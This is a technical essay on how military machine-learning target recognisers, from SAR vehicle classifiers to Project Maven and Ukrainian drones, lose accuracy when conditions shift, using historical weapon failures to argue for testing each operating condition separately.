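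ConvNeXt's accuracy varied with the direction the vehicle faced, which an average over all directions hides. After training on vehicles facing 0° to 60°, the model got 37% right for those facing 300° to 360°, next to the training range, but only 11% for 240° to 300°. Accuracy rose to 20% for vehicles facing 180° to 240°, directly opposite the training range, probably because a car has much the same outline from behind as from the front.

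Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the change of place and also scored the same trained networks on held-back images of the open ground. The networks got 96.8% right on open ground and 22.8% in the city, factory and wood. A tester who treated the held-back images, of which there were about 1,960, as independent demands would have reported a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate, but the networks failed on 77.2% of images in the new places.

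The score on open ground is somewhat inflated because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, and a random split puts some in the training set and some among the held-back images. A stricter split would have lowered that score and made the loss smaller, but the score in the new places would have been just as bad.

### Gaps between viewing angles

Shaya also measured the effect of the depression angle on its own. Every network had 230 training images per vehicle type, whichever angles they came from. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained at a single angle. Where the training and test angles match, the score comes from images held back from training.

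| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

Across all the combinations Shaya tried, including networks trained at two or three angles, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Adding training angles did not help if the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% when tested at 45°, but one that divided its images between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because it had seen fewer images from 30°, the angle closer to the test. An army that collected more images at every angle might do better, but Shaya did not test this.

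More training images from the wrong angle don't help much either. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on about three times as many images at 15° as Shaya did. Their network scored about 9 points higher than Shaya's at 30° and 4 points higher at 45°, but 1 point lower at 60°. The experiments used different training recipes and test images, so the small differences mean little, but the extra data clearly did not fix the problem at 60°.

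An army can photograph its own tanks from every angle, but may have only a few views of an enemy's, all from shallow angles. Shaya simulated this by training networks on images of 30 vehicle types at two depression angles and of another 10 at only one, then testing them on all 40 types at the angle missing from the training images of the other 10.

| Angle with all types → angle with 10 missing | Accuracy on the 10 if no type had images there | Accuracy on the 10 if the other 30 did | Accuracy on the other 30 |
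|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Collecting images of the other 30 types made recognition of the missing 10 worse. At the largest gap, the networks misidentified 89.5% of images of the missing types as one of the 30. Shaya attributes this to the networks learning to associate steep views with the types they had seen from that angle. For the army in this example, that would mean mistaking an enemy tank for one of its own. A single accuracy figure for all 40 types would partly hide the problem, because the networks did fairly well on the other 30.

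### MSTAR and the grass around the vehicles

Teachers of machine learning often tell an unverified story about an army that trained a network to find tanks in photographs. The network seemed to do very well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to distinguish the weather instead. Versions differ, and they usually lack a date, a named researcher or any data. MSTAR, the American radar data from the 1990s, provides a well-documented case of a similar problem.

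Recognisers now score about 99% on MSTAR's standard test, in which they are trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tested on images taken at 15°. The tests under extended operating conditions are harder, but Liu and colleagues report that many algorithms have also reached peak performance on those that change the angle or vehicle version. However, most of the public images come from one location and from angles of 15° or 17°, and some vehicle types have no images at other angles. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well recognisers would perform in new surroundings.

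Shaya tested how much the surroundings matter by blacking out the middle of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, which left only a 16-pixel border of ground. Networks trained and tested on these borders identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types. Accuracy was 98.5% for networks given only the middle of the image and 99.1% for those given the whole image.

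A network can identify a vehicle type from the ground because the images of each type often share one background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, add that the texture of the ground and the strength of the vehicle's echo relative to it are similar in the training and test images. A network that relies on the ground therefore does well on the test, and its score doesn't reveal the mistake.

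According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods relied on the shared ground, and warned against applying MSTAR results to real conditions. In a later experiment that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues blacked out the ground for a classifier that had trained on whole images, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. By contrast, the networks that reached 98.5% when they saw only the middle of the image had trained on such images. The vehicle contains enough information to identify it, but a network trained on whole images may not learn to use it. The black areas, which the classifier had never seen, could also explain part of the fall. Geng and colleagues avoided that problem by swapping in other ground, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

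The newer data have the same weakness. On ATRNet-STAR's random split, networks that saw only the surroundings scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing among the 40 types. When Shaya trained networks on open ground and tested them in the city, factory and woods, hiding the surroundings raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the surroundings were misleading the networks.

Shaya takes this as a direct measurement of the effect that Liu and colleagues had suspected, but it accounts for only 8 of the 74 points that the networks lost. The true effect could be larger, because Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box is only 45, so about two thirds of the "vehicle-only" picture was still ground. Buildings and trees can also change the radar image of the vehicle itself by putting it in shadow or adding their own echoes on top of it, and a mask around the vehicle does not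 remove these effects.

### Newer and larger models

ATRNet-STAR allows a rough comparison of older and newer networks. VGG16, a design from 2014, scored 88.8% on the random split, and ConvNeXt, from 2022, scored 96.0%. ConvNeXt was also about 10 points better after a change of frequency, polarisation or depression angle. But in new places it scored 16.5%, 5 points below VGG16.

ResNet18 and ResNet34 give the fairest comparison of size because they share a design but have 18 and 34 layers. The larger network scored 1 to 3 points higher in most tests and 2 points higher in new places, where it still got only 18.0% right. Design made more difference than size. HDANet, which also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, had the best score in new places, 33.6%. On the random split it scored 7 points below ConvNeXt, so a buyer who chose by that score would have rejected it.

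The same thing happened in Liu and colleagues' detection tests, in which a model has to find the vehicle as well as name it. Of six detectors, SARATR-X had the highest score on the random split (95.5 out of 100) and the lowest in new places (20.4).

Shaya found that SARATR-X, which was pretrained on 180,000 radar images, relied less on the vehicle than ConvNeXt did. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 6 points on MSTAR and 4 points on ATRNet-STAR, although the two were nearly equal on whole images. One possible reason is that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images mostly means learning what ground looks like, but Shaya did not test this. In new places, Shaya's SARATR-X scored 6 points below ConvNeXt, whereas Liu and colleagues' scored 3 points above it, so which model does better depends on how researchers train them.

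None of these networks is large by current standards. In early tests, Shaya found that general image-and-text models did much worse than the specialised networks on MSTAR, but the general models had no further training on vehicles. The tests therefore do not show how well a much larger model would perform in a new place after such training.

### Aircraft in satellite pictures of California

A move within one American state can be enough to change the inputs, even with ordinary photographs. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) describes a network that learned to tell satellite pictures with aircraft from those without. The study used about 20,000 pictures from southern California and 12,000 from northern California, and tested the southern-trained network on pictures from both regions.

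The researchers wanted to know whether errors in the north were more common on pictures unlike those from the south. They measured the difference between pictures with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as one assigns more probability to values that are unlikely under the other.

| Northern pictures | Distance from southern pictures of the same class, if classified correctly | If misclassified |
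|---|---|---|
| With aircraft | 0.94 | 1.99 |
| Without aircraft | 2.34 | 3.11 |

In both classes, the misclassified pictures were farther from the southern ones than the correctly classified pictures were. But no single distance cut-off would separate correct from incorrect classifications, because the correctly classified pictures without aircraft (2.34) were farther away than the misclassified pictures with aircraft (1.99). Dividing the pictures this way also requires the correct labels, which an army often won't have for images from a new war.

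A simpler measure uses recorded conditions instead of pixels. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of combinations of conditions in the new data that never occur in the old data. In an invented example, northern pictures contain 12 combinations of terrain and season, and 3 of them, such as mountains in winter, are missing from the southern pictures. The measure is 3/12, or 25%. It ignores how often each combination occurs, so it would be 25% whether those 3 made up 1% of northern pictures or 60%.

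### Project Maven

Public accuracy figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in drone video and satellite images, are hard to interpret. Several come from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Similarly, a change of background caused some of the largest losses in the radar results. The review also says the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, but it gives no percentages for either.

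In another published comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The number of images, the mix of targets and the weather in those tests are not public. If Maven's 60% came from 50 images, its true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. With 5,000 independent images, the range would be about 59% to 61%. If the test had little snow, neither range would be much evidence of Maven's accuracy during a winter in Ukraine.

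The early figures seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The software later became more helpful, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

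The two accounts may describe different places or different versions of the software, or they could both be true of the same version in the same place. Suppose 100 vehicles pass a drone, and the algorithm finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and trees as vehicles. It has found 80% of the vehicles, yet 56% of its detections are wrong. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what the testers counted as a success.

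*Point, click, destroy* also gives a figure for false alarms, which most reports leave out. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000 incorrect detections. The review does not give the number of correct detections in the same area, which would show how much of an analyst's time the false alarms waste.

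Outsiders have little chance of filling these gaps. According to Kraus, Maven's budget is classified and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Manson relied on hundreds of interviews. Percentages from interviews are useful, but they can't replace a test report with a count of failures in each condition.

### The Air Force trial of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account. The program first received data from a sensor looking at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from a different sensor looking almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident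 in its answers.

The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers during the second part of the test, so the figures do not show a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Defense One says that the program had performed well under perfect conditions but gives no score, so the size of the loss is unknown. The number of images and the names of the sensors are not public either.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result can't show which change caused the loss. The angle is a plausible cause, since in Shaya's radar results a 45° difference in depression angle was enough to lower accuracy to about 26%. That comparison is loose because the Air Force used different sensors and targets.

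The program's confidence scores were also far too high. Had they been accurate, about 90 of every 100 labels would have been correct, but in the trial only about 25 were. Ignoring labels with low confidence would not have helped much, because the wrong labels also had high scores. Simpson blamed the training data and said the result was no reason for the Air Force to stop working on such programs.

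A later Air Force Times article says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with data from a second sensor and does not mention field use. The trial is good evidence that a change of sensor and view can ruin a recogniser's accuracy, but it did not measure performance in combat.

### From these losses to a wartime failure rate

The largest losses in the radar experiments would overstate the loss in many wars. Researchers trained these networks on deliberately narrow data, such as open ground only, while a careful army would collect images from as many places as it could. Every image in the harder tests also came from the new condition. In a war, only some demands would. If 30% of a unit's demands came from new kinds of place, and Shaya's networks did as well on the rest as they did on held-back images, the overall failure rate would be

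0.70 × 3.2% + 0.30 × 77.2% ≈ 25.4%

which is bad, but only a third of 77.2%. The criterion for failure is also strict. ATRNet-STAR includes two models of mini car from different makers, and mistaking one for the other counts as a failure. A soldier who only needs to tell cars from trucks could ignore that mistake.

In other respects the experiments are too easy. Liu and colleagues collected most of the images at night, in light wind and without rain. They kept the vehicles a set distance apart and seem to have used only one vehicle of each type, so the networks never had to recognise another vehicle of the same type with different dents or cargo. Most of the tests changed one listed condition at a time, whereas a move to a new theatre can change the ground, the viewing angle and the vehicles together.

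The team also could not label some vehicles because trees or buildings hid too much of them. The accuracy figures exclude those vehicles. An enemy trying to avoid detection will park under trees, so vehicles like these could make up a large share of wartime demands.

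## How war changes the conditions

In a war, the theatre, the season, the sensor and the enemy's tactics can all change, sometimes in the same week. Some changes only make tested conditions more or less common, while others introduce untested conditions. A tester who knows the failure rate in snow can work out how more snow will affect the overall failure rate, but has no failure rate for vehicles under a kind of net developed after the test.

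| Source of change | Can planners foresee it? | How fast does it come? | What does it do to the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | They can list likely places but may not know which one | Days or weeks, as units deploy | Changes the mix, and often adds new ground, buildings and vehicles |
| Season | Yes, from the calendar | Weeks, though snow can fall overnight | Changes the mix, or adds a condition if no test took place in that season |
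| Sensor | Usually, because their own side buys it | One day, when a unit receives it | Can change every image at once |
| Enemy tactics | Only in outline | Days for paint or nets, months for new equipment | Changes the mix and adds conditions, again and again |

A change of season is the easiest change to foresee, but testers can still easily leave it out. A test that runs from May to August has no snow or bare trees, and waiting for them would delay the programme by half a year. A new sensor is also easy to foresee, but a team that has tested a recogniser with one camera may have no results for the next camera.

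The best-documented cases involve older weapons. None of the three below used machine learning, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often a learned recogniser would fail. They are useful because records exist of both the expected conditions and the combat conditions.

### The Sparrow missile over Vietnam

The Sparrow was a radar-guided missile and the main air-to-air weapon of the American F-4 fighter. Engineers designed it to hit large bombers flying high and straight, and most tests used targets of that kind. Over North Vietnam, crews fired it at MiGs, small Soviet-built fighters that often flew low and turned hard.

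*All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2015), a history of Air Force missiles and guns, reports that testers had predicted 71% of Sparrow missiles would hit. In April and May 1966, Air Force F-4 crews tried to fire 16 and shot down one MiG. One hit in 16 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the hit rate, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap. In a larger sample, CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* counts 27 hits from 340 Sparrows, or 8%, during Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968.

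In 1968 the US Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out what had gone wrong. His team's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969) divides a Sparrow missile shot into steps that must all succeed. The table gives the success rate for each step.

| Step | Tests of new missiles | Practice firings by the fleet | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's control system and missile guidance both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
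| Motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The last row of each column is the product of the rows above it. The largest drop, from 57% to 23%, happened in the United States, with no enemy present. It came mostly from the aircraft's missile control system, which worked 87% of the time in the first set of tests and 57% in the second. The Navy's reviewers blamed poor maintenance and reliability, including wear on missiles that aircraft had carried on many flights before firing them.

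Combat then cut the success rate from 23% to 13%, and most of that loss came from the crew's step. This step includes shots from outside the missile's envelope, for example when a crew fired at a low, turning MiG with a computer that engineers had set up for high, steady bombers. If crews had done this step as well in combat as in practice, the combat rate would have been

0.34 × 0.75 × 0.96 × 0.74 ≈ 18%

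Predicting combat success from the fleet's practice firings would therefore have overestimated it by a factor of less than two, while predicting it from tests of new missiles would have overestimated it by a factor of more than four. The missile was designed to shoot down bombers and was then used against MiGs. That change of target contributed to the total drop in success, but by less than one might expect.

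The Air Force could have foreseen small, agile targets, because it had fought MiGs in Korea ten years earlier. It also had little test evidence of its own. Fino describes a 1964 evaluation of the F-4C, the Air Force's version of the fighter, in which testers planned 46 Sparrow shots but launched only four missiles. The scoring equipment failed on all four. They still described the aircraft's air-to-air capability as "somewhat apparent" in their report.

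Some of the change came from American commanders, who fit none of the four sources in the first table, so testers could not have predicted the firing ranges from the enemy's behaviour alone. The F-4's radar could find a MiG at 30 miles or more, and crews could have launched a Sparrow from three to five miles away. But the fighter had no reliable electronic way to tell a MiG from an American aircraft, so commanders required crews to identify the target by eye before firing. That brought them close enough for the MiG pilot to see them and start turning, and sometimes inside the missile's minimum range of about 3,000 feet.

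### A Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, Congress's audit office, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

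The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on. To predict where a target would appear next, it converted that count into seconds. It could store only 24 bits per number, so the conversion had a small error that grew with the count. The radar then looked for the target in a box of sky called the range gate, and the error shifted that box away from the target in proportion to the running time and the target's speed.

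| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m |

A shift of 55 metres was 20% of the Patriot's range gate, the area where its radar looked for the target. The shift reached 50% after the system had run for about 20 hours, and at that point it could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

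Engineers had designed Patriot for Europe, where it would move every few hours to avoid detection and shoot at Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place to guard an air base, and its targets flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. Because the shift is proportional to both time and speed, the two changes multiply. Four hours with a 1,500 mph target would give a shift of

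20% × (4 / 8) × (1,500 / 3,750) = 4%

which would hardly matter. A hundred hours with a Scud gives 250%. The fault was the same in both places, but in Europe it might have stayed hidden for the life of the system.

A list of operating conditions for each target would not have revealed this problem. Two Scuds with the same speed, height and direction would have had the same entry, even if one arrived an hour after the crew switched on the computer and the other four days after. A learned tracker that carries information from frame to frame could have a similar fault, so testers need to know how long it will run without a restart.

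The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, from data that Israeli commanders had collected with recorders attached to their batteries. American commanders had chosen not to attach recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users did not run Patriot for eight hours at a time, and did not calculate when it would stop working. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

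There is no reliable figure for Patriot's hit rate in combat during the Gulf War. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well the system performed, which involved two official Army studies and an analysis by two MIT scientists.

### Two wrong shots among 41,000 flights

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot units also fired on two friendly aircraft, which the system had classified as enemy missiles, and killed three crew members.

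Those two shots look very different depending on the denominator. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the rate at 18% of engagements, which agrees with 2 out of 11. But friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been

41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000

observations of friendly aircraft. The true number is unknown, since most flights passed only some of the units and one unit could observe the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board estimates only that the possible observations were "in the millions". With 2.46 million, two wrong shots are about one in 1.2 million.

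The expected number of wrong shots is the number of observations multiplied by the chance that one observation ends in a wrong shot.

| Chance of a wrong shot per observation | Expected wrong shots | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2% |

(The last column assumes that the observations are independent. The expected number does not need that assumption.)

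A commander who accepted an error rate of even one in a million for this war should have expected to lose two or three aircraft. Testing could hardly have ruled out such a rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a wrong shot is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million observations without one.

The same system could have been a good choice for a different war. If the enemy fired 900 missiles and friendly aircraft made only 4,100 flights, the 60 units would fire about 0.25 wrong shots on average, at a rate of one per million observations. An automatic system would be valuable because people could not keep up with the missiles. The Defense Science Board says that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for 2003, when there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

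Much of this was foreseeable. Planners knew roughly how many flights the air forces would make. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many exercises, and the Board's members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The crews had also prepared for a different mix of missiles and aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, which said that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied".

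### Learned components in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia both use machine-learning recognition systems, but there is little good evidence on how often they fail. Most public information comes from governments at war or companies that sell drones, and both have a stake in how the systems are seen. Think tanks and outside researchers often rely on interviews with these same governments and companies.

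The official accounts mostly describe scale and purpose. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are already striking targets. Some find vehicles and people in images, some keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the link to the operator, and some navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map.

Accounts from more independent sources suggest that full autonomy was still uncommon when they were published. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* treats the abilities of Tyuvik, a Russian attack drone that entered serial production in 2025, as claims by its developers. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer for Ukraine's National Guard said that current drones automate single tasks, such as tracking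 a target or steering the last part of an attack. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, a developer said thousands of automatic interceptor systems could be in place by the end of 2026. The deputy defence minister said in the same article that such a system did not yet exist, but that Ukraine had put parts of it into some devices.

According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, drones can recognise targets from up to 2 kilometres away in optimal conditions, but from an average of 1 kilometre in combat. At half the distance, a vehicle covers four times as many pixels on the same camera, so these recognisers seem to need a much larger image of the target in combat. However, comparing a maximum with an average exaggerates the difference, and neither figure measures how often recognition fails.

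Season affects navigation as well as the recogniser, because jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable and developers have turned to cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian company, KrattWorks, that added a neural network to its drones so they could navigate by sight. Unlike a satellite signal, the ground changes between January and July, so a drone with a map made from summer photographs may struggle once the leaves have fallen or snow has covered the tracks between fields. Enemy jamming can therefore lead an army to use a new sensor that is more sensitive to the season.

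The enemy can also change how a vehicle looks. Nets break up its outline, and a metal cage gives a tank a shape that may not appear in any training image. Maven reportedly had the same kind of difficulty in Ukraine with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Russian forces were painting vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse computer vision. Todd Humphreys, who works at the lab, called the striped vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images the model learned from. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on expert judgement rather than a count of failures. CSIS, however, says that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive people. Both claims could be true, either of different models or of the same model before and after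 retraining.

The problem of many encounters also applies to drones that search for their own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, told Gwara Media that Russia used AI-driven V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 (*Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*). He said an operator can show such a drone what a warehouse looks like and tell it to attack the first one it sees. Suppose the drone passes 500 other buildings on the way and has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a warehouse. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it reaches the warehouse without attacking something else is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1% per building, the drone's chance of reaching the warehouse is about 61%.

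### How often developers have to retrain

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. CSIS says models need continuous updates from the battlefield as the enemy gets better at evasion, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russian firms that retrain continuously on civilian and security data. "Continuously" could mean every night or every few months. KrattWorks gives a more specific figure, though for a whole drone rather than a recogniser. It sent its first drones to Ukraine in mid-2022, expecting to redesign them after about six months, but jamming made them obsolete in three.

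The delay matters as much as the frequency. Suppose the enemy changes its paint every 90 days. The recogniser fails on 60% of newly painted vehicles until retraining, and on 10% afterwards. If collecting images, labelling them, training the model and delivering it takes 30 days, the average failure rate is

(30 × 60% + 60 × 10%) / 90 ≈ 27%

If retraining takes 15 days, the average falls to about 18%. If the enemy repaints every 30 days and retraining also takes 30 days, the rate stays at 60% because each new model arrives just as the paint changes. In 1991, the Army took 15 days to get corrected software to Dhahran after receiving the Israeli data, and spent 10 of those days on delivery.

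Ukraine has combat data that no army can collect in peacetime. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, describes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. He says that Ukraine constantly updates this collection and will let allies train models on it. Frames from the same flight are similar, so the collection contains less information than the number of frames suggests. If 30,000 flights supplied 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same flight, the effective sample size of the 3 million frames would be about 59,000. That is still a large sample, but an ally that expects to fight in a jungle or at sea would need to add its own images.

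Frequent retraining also leaves less time for testing, even though each new model needs its own test. A team that retrains every two weeks could rerun its old test images in an afternoon, but those images show targets as they were painted last month and may not represent current conditions.

### When the enemy responds to the failure rates

In the formula R = Σ qᵢθᵢ, the share of each condition (qᵢ) has so far not depended on its failure rate (θᵢ). An enemy who learns which conditions make the recogniser fail often may move into them, and then the shares depend on the failure rates.

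Suppose a recogniser in a desert war fails on 2% of vehicles by day and 10% at night, and 40% of demands come at night. Its overall failure rate is 5.2%. If the enemy notices and moves until 80% of demands come at night, the rate rises to 8.4%, although the recogniser has not changed. Developers then retrain the model and cut the night rate to 4%. On the new mix they should expect 3.6%. But the enemy goes back to driving by day, now under nets that defeat the recogniser 15% of the time. If half of all demands are netted vehicles by day, 10% are uncovered vehicles by day and 40% come at night, the rate is 9.3%. Every calculation was correct for the mix of the moment. (A tester can also compute the worst mix that an enemy could choose, which avoids having to guess the next move.)

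This argument holds only if the enemy notices the weakness, can move, and gains more than it loses by moving.

Weaknesses in the recogniser can be hard for the enemy to notice, because it sees only which of its vehicles come back, not how the recogniser labels them. If a correct label leads to the loss of the vehicle on one trip in five, vehicles fail to return from 19.6% of trips by day and 18.0% at night. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test at the 5% level, the enemy would need records of about 9,300 trips in each condition. If striped paint raised the recogniser's failure rate to 80%, losses would fall to 4% of trips, and about 60 trips with paint and 60 without would be enough. Enemies should therefore find large weaknesses quickly and small ones slowly or never. An enemy who captures a drone with the recogniser on board can instead test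 it directly by showing it pictures.

An enemy can also move into conditions where the recogniser works poorly without having noticed its weakness. MiG pilots turned hard because fighter pilots do that when attacked, and the American missiles happened to handle hard turns worst. Drivers who travel at night to hide from human observers may also be hiding from the recogniser. But habits formed against other weapons could just as easily take the enemy into conditions where the recogniser works well.

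Commanders can control some conditions but not others. They cannot make it snow, but they can often wait for darkness or fog, and they can buy nets. In 2003 the main danger from Patriot came from the number of friendly flights, which Iraq did not control. Iraq also had no direct control over Patriot's long running time in 1991, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that Iraq knew about the clock error.

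There is better evidence of movement from Vietnam. In late 1966, according to Fino, American commanders kept F-4s away from areas with North Vietnamese SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles because the F-4s had neither jamming nor warning equipment. MiGs operated in the same areas. That December, an American study reported that MiG activity had surged and that the MiGs were having some success harassing American aircraft. The North Vietnamese seem to have noticed the F-4s' absence and exploited it within weeks, but missing fighters are much easier to notice than a change in a failure rate.

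A rough calculation can show whether a move is worth its cost. Suppose each vehicle is worth $2 million and driving at night cuts the chance of losing it by 1.6 percentage points, which saves an average of $32,000 a trip. If accidents and late deliveries at night cost $50,000 a trip, the enemy should keep driving by day, even though it knows that the recogniser is worse at night. By contrast, a $500 coat of paint that raises the recogniser's failure rate by one percentage point saves about $4,000 a trip, so it pays for itself on the first trip. Cheap measures can spread even when they barely work, so stripes on Russian vehicles are weak evidence that the stripes defeat the recogniser. The stripes might even make the vehicles easier for human observers to spot.

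The recogniser's own users respond to its failure rates as well. Fino cites reports that F-4 crews had lost much of their confidence in the Sparrow by the end of May 1966. A unit that knows its recogniser is poor in snow may stop using it there, which pulls the profile in the opposite direction from the enemy. In the invented war with a 16.0% failure rate, leaving out the snow would bring the rate down to

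(0.2% + 0.8% + 3.0%) / 0.60 ≈ 6.7%

The recogniser would be no better than before, and someone else would have to find the 40% of vehicles that are in snow.

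## Testing by operating condition

Testers cannot know the mix of conditions in a future war, but they can measure how often a recogniser fails in each condition. If they keep those results apart, analysts can later combine them for whatever mix the war brings. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and it has five steps:

1. Choose the strata, which are groups of demands that share the same operating conditions, such as vehicles in snow.
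2. Decide how many demands to run in each stratum (nᵢ).
3. Draw the demands within each stratum at random, for example by choosing vehicles, positions and times by lot instead of using the field nearest the road.
4. Count the failures (kᵢ) and divide by nᵢ to estimate the stratum's failure rate.
5. Multiply each rate by the stratum's share of demands in the profile of interest (qᵢ) and add the results.

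The combined estimate is

R̂ = Σ qᵢ × (kᵢ / nᵢ)

For the invented recogniser in the colder war, this comes to the familiar 16.0%. Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if testers repeated the whole test, is

Σ qᵢ²θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) / nᵢ

The outcome of a single demand that fails with probability θᵢ has variance θᵢ(1 − θᵢ), and averaging nᵢ independent demands divides that variance by nᵢ. Multiplying the average by qᵢ multiplies its variance by qᵢ². The strata are independent, so their variances add. Testers don't know θᵢ, so they use the observed failure rates instead.

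| Condition | Wartime share | Failure rate | Test demands | Contribution to variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert day | 10% | 2% | 600 | 0.0000003 | 0.02% |
| Temperate summer | 20% | 4% | 250 | 0.0000061 | 0.4% |
| Night infrared | 30% | 10% | 130 | 0.0000623 | 3.6% |
| Snow | 40% | 30% | 20 | 0.0016800 | 96% |
| Total | 100% | | 1,000 | 0.0017488 | 100% |

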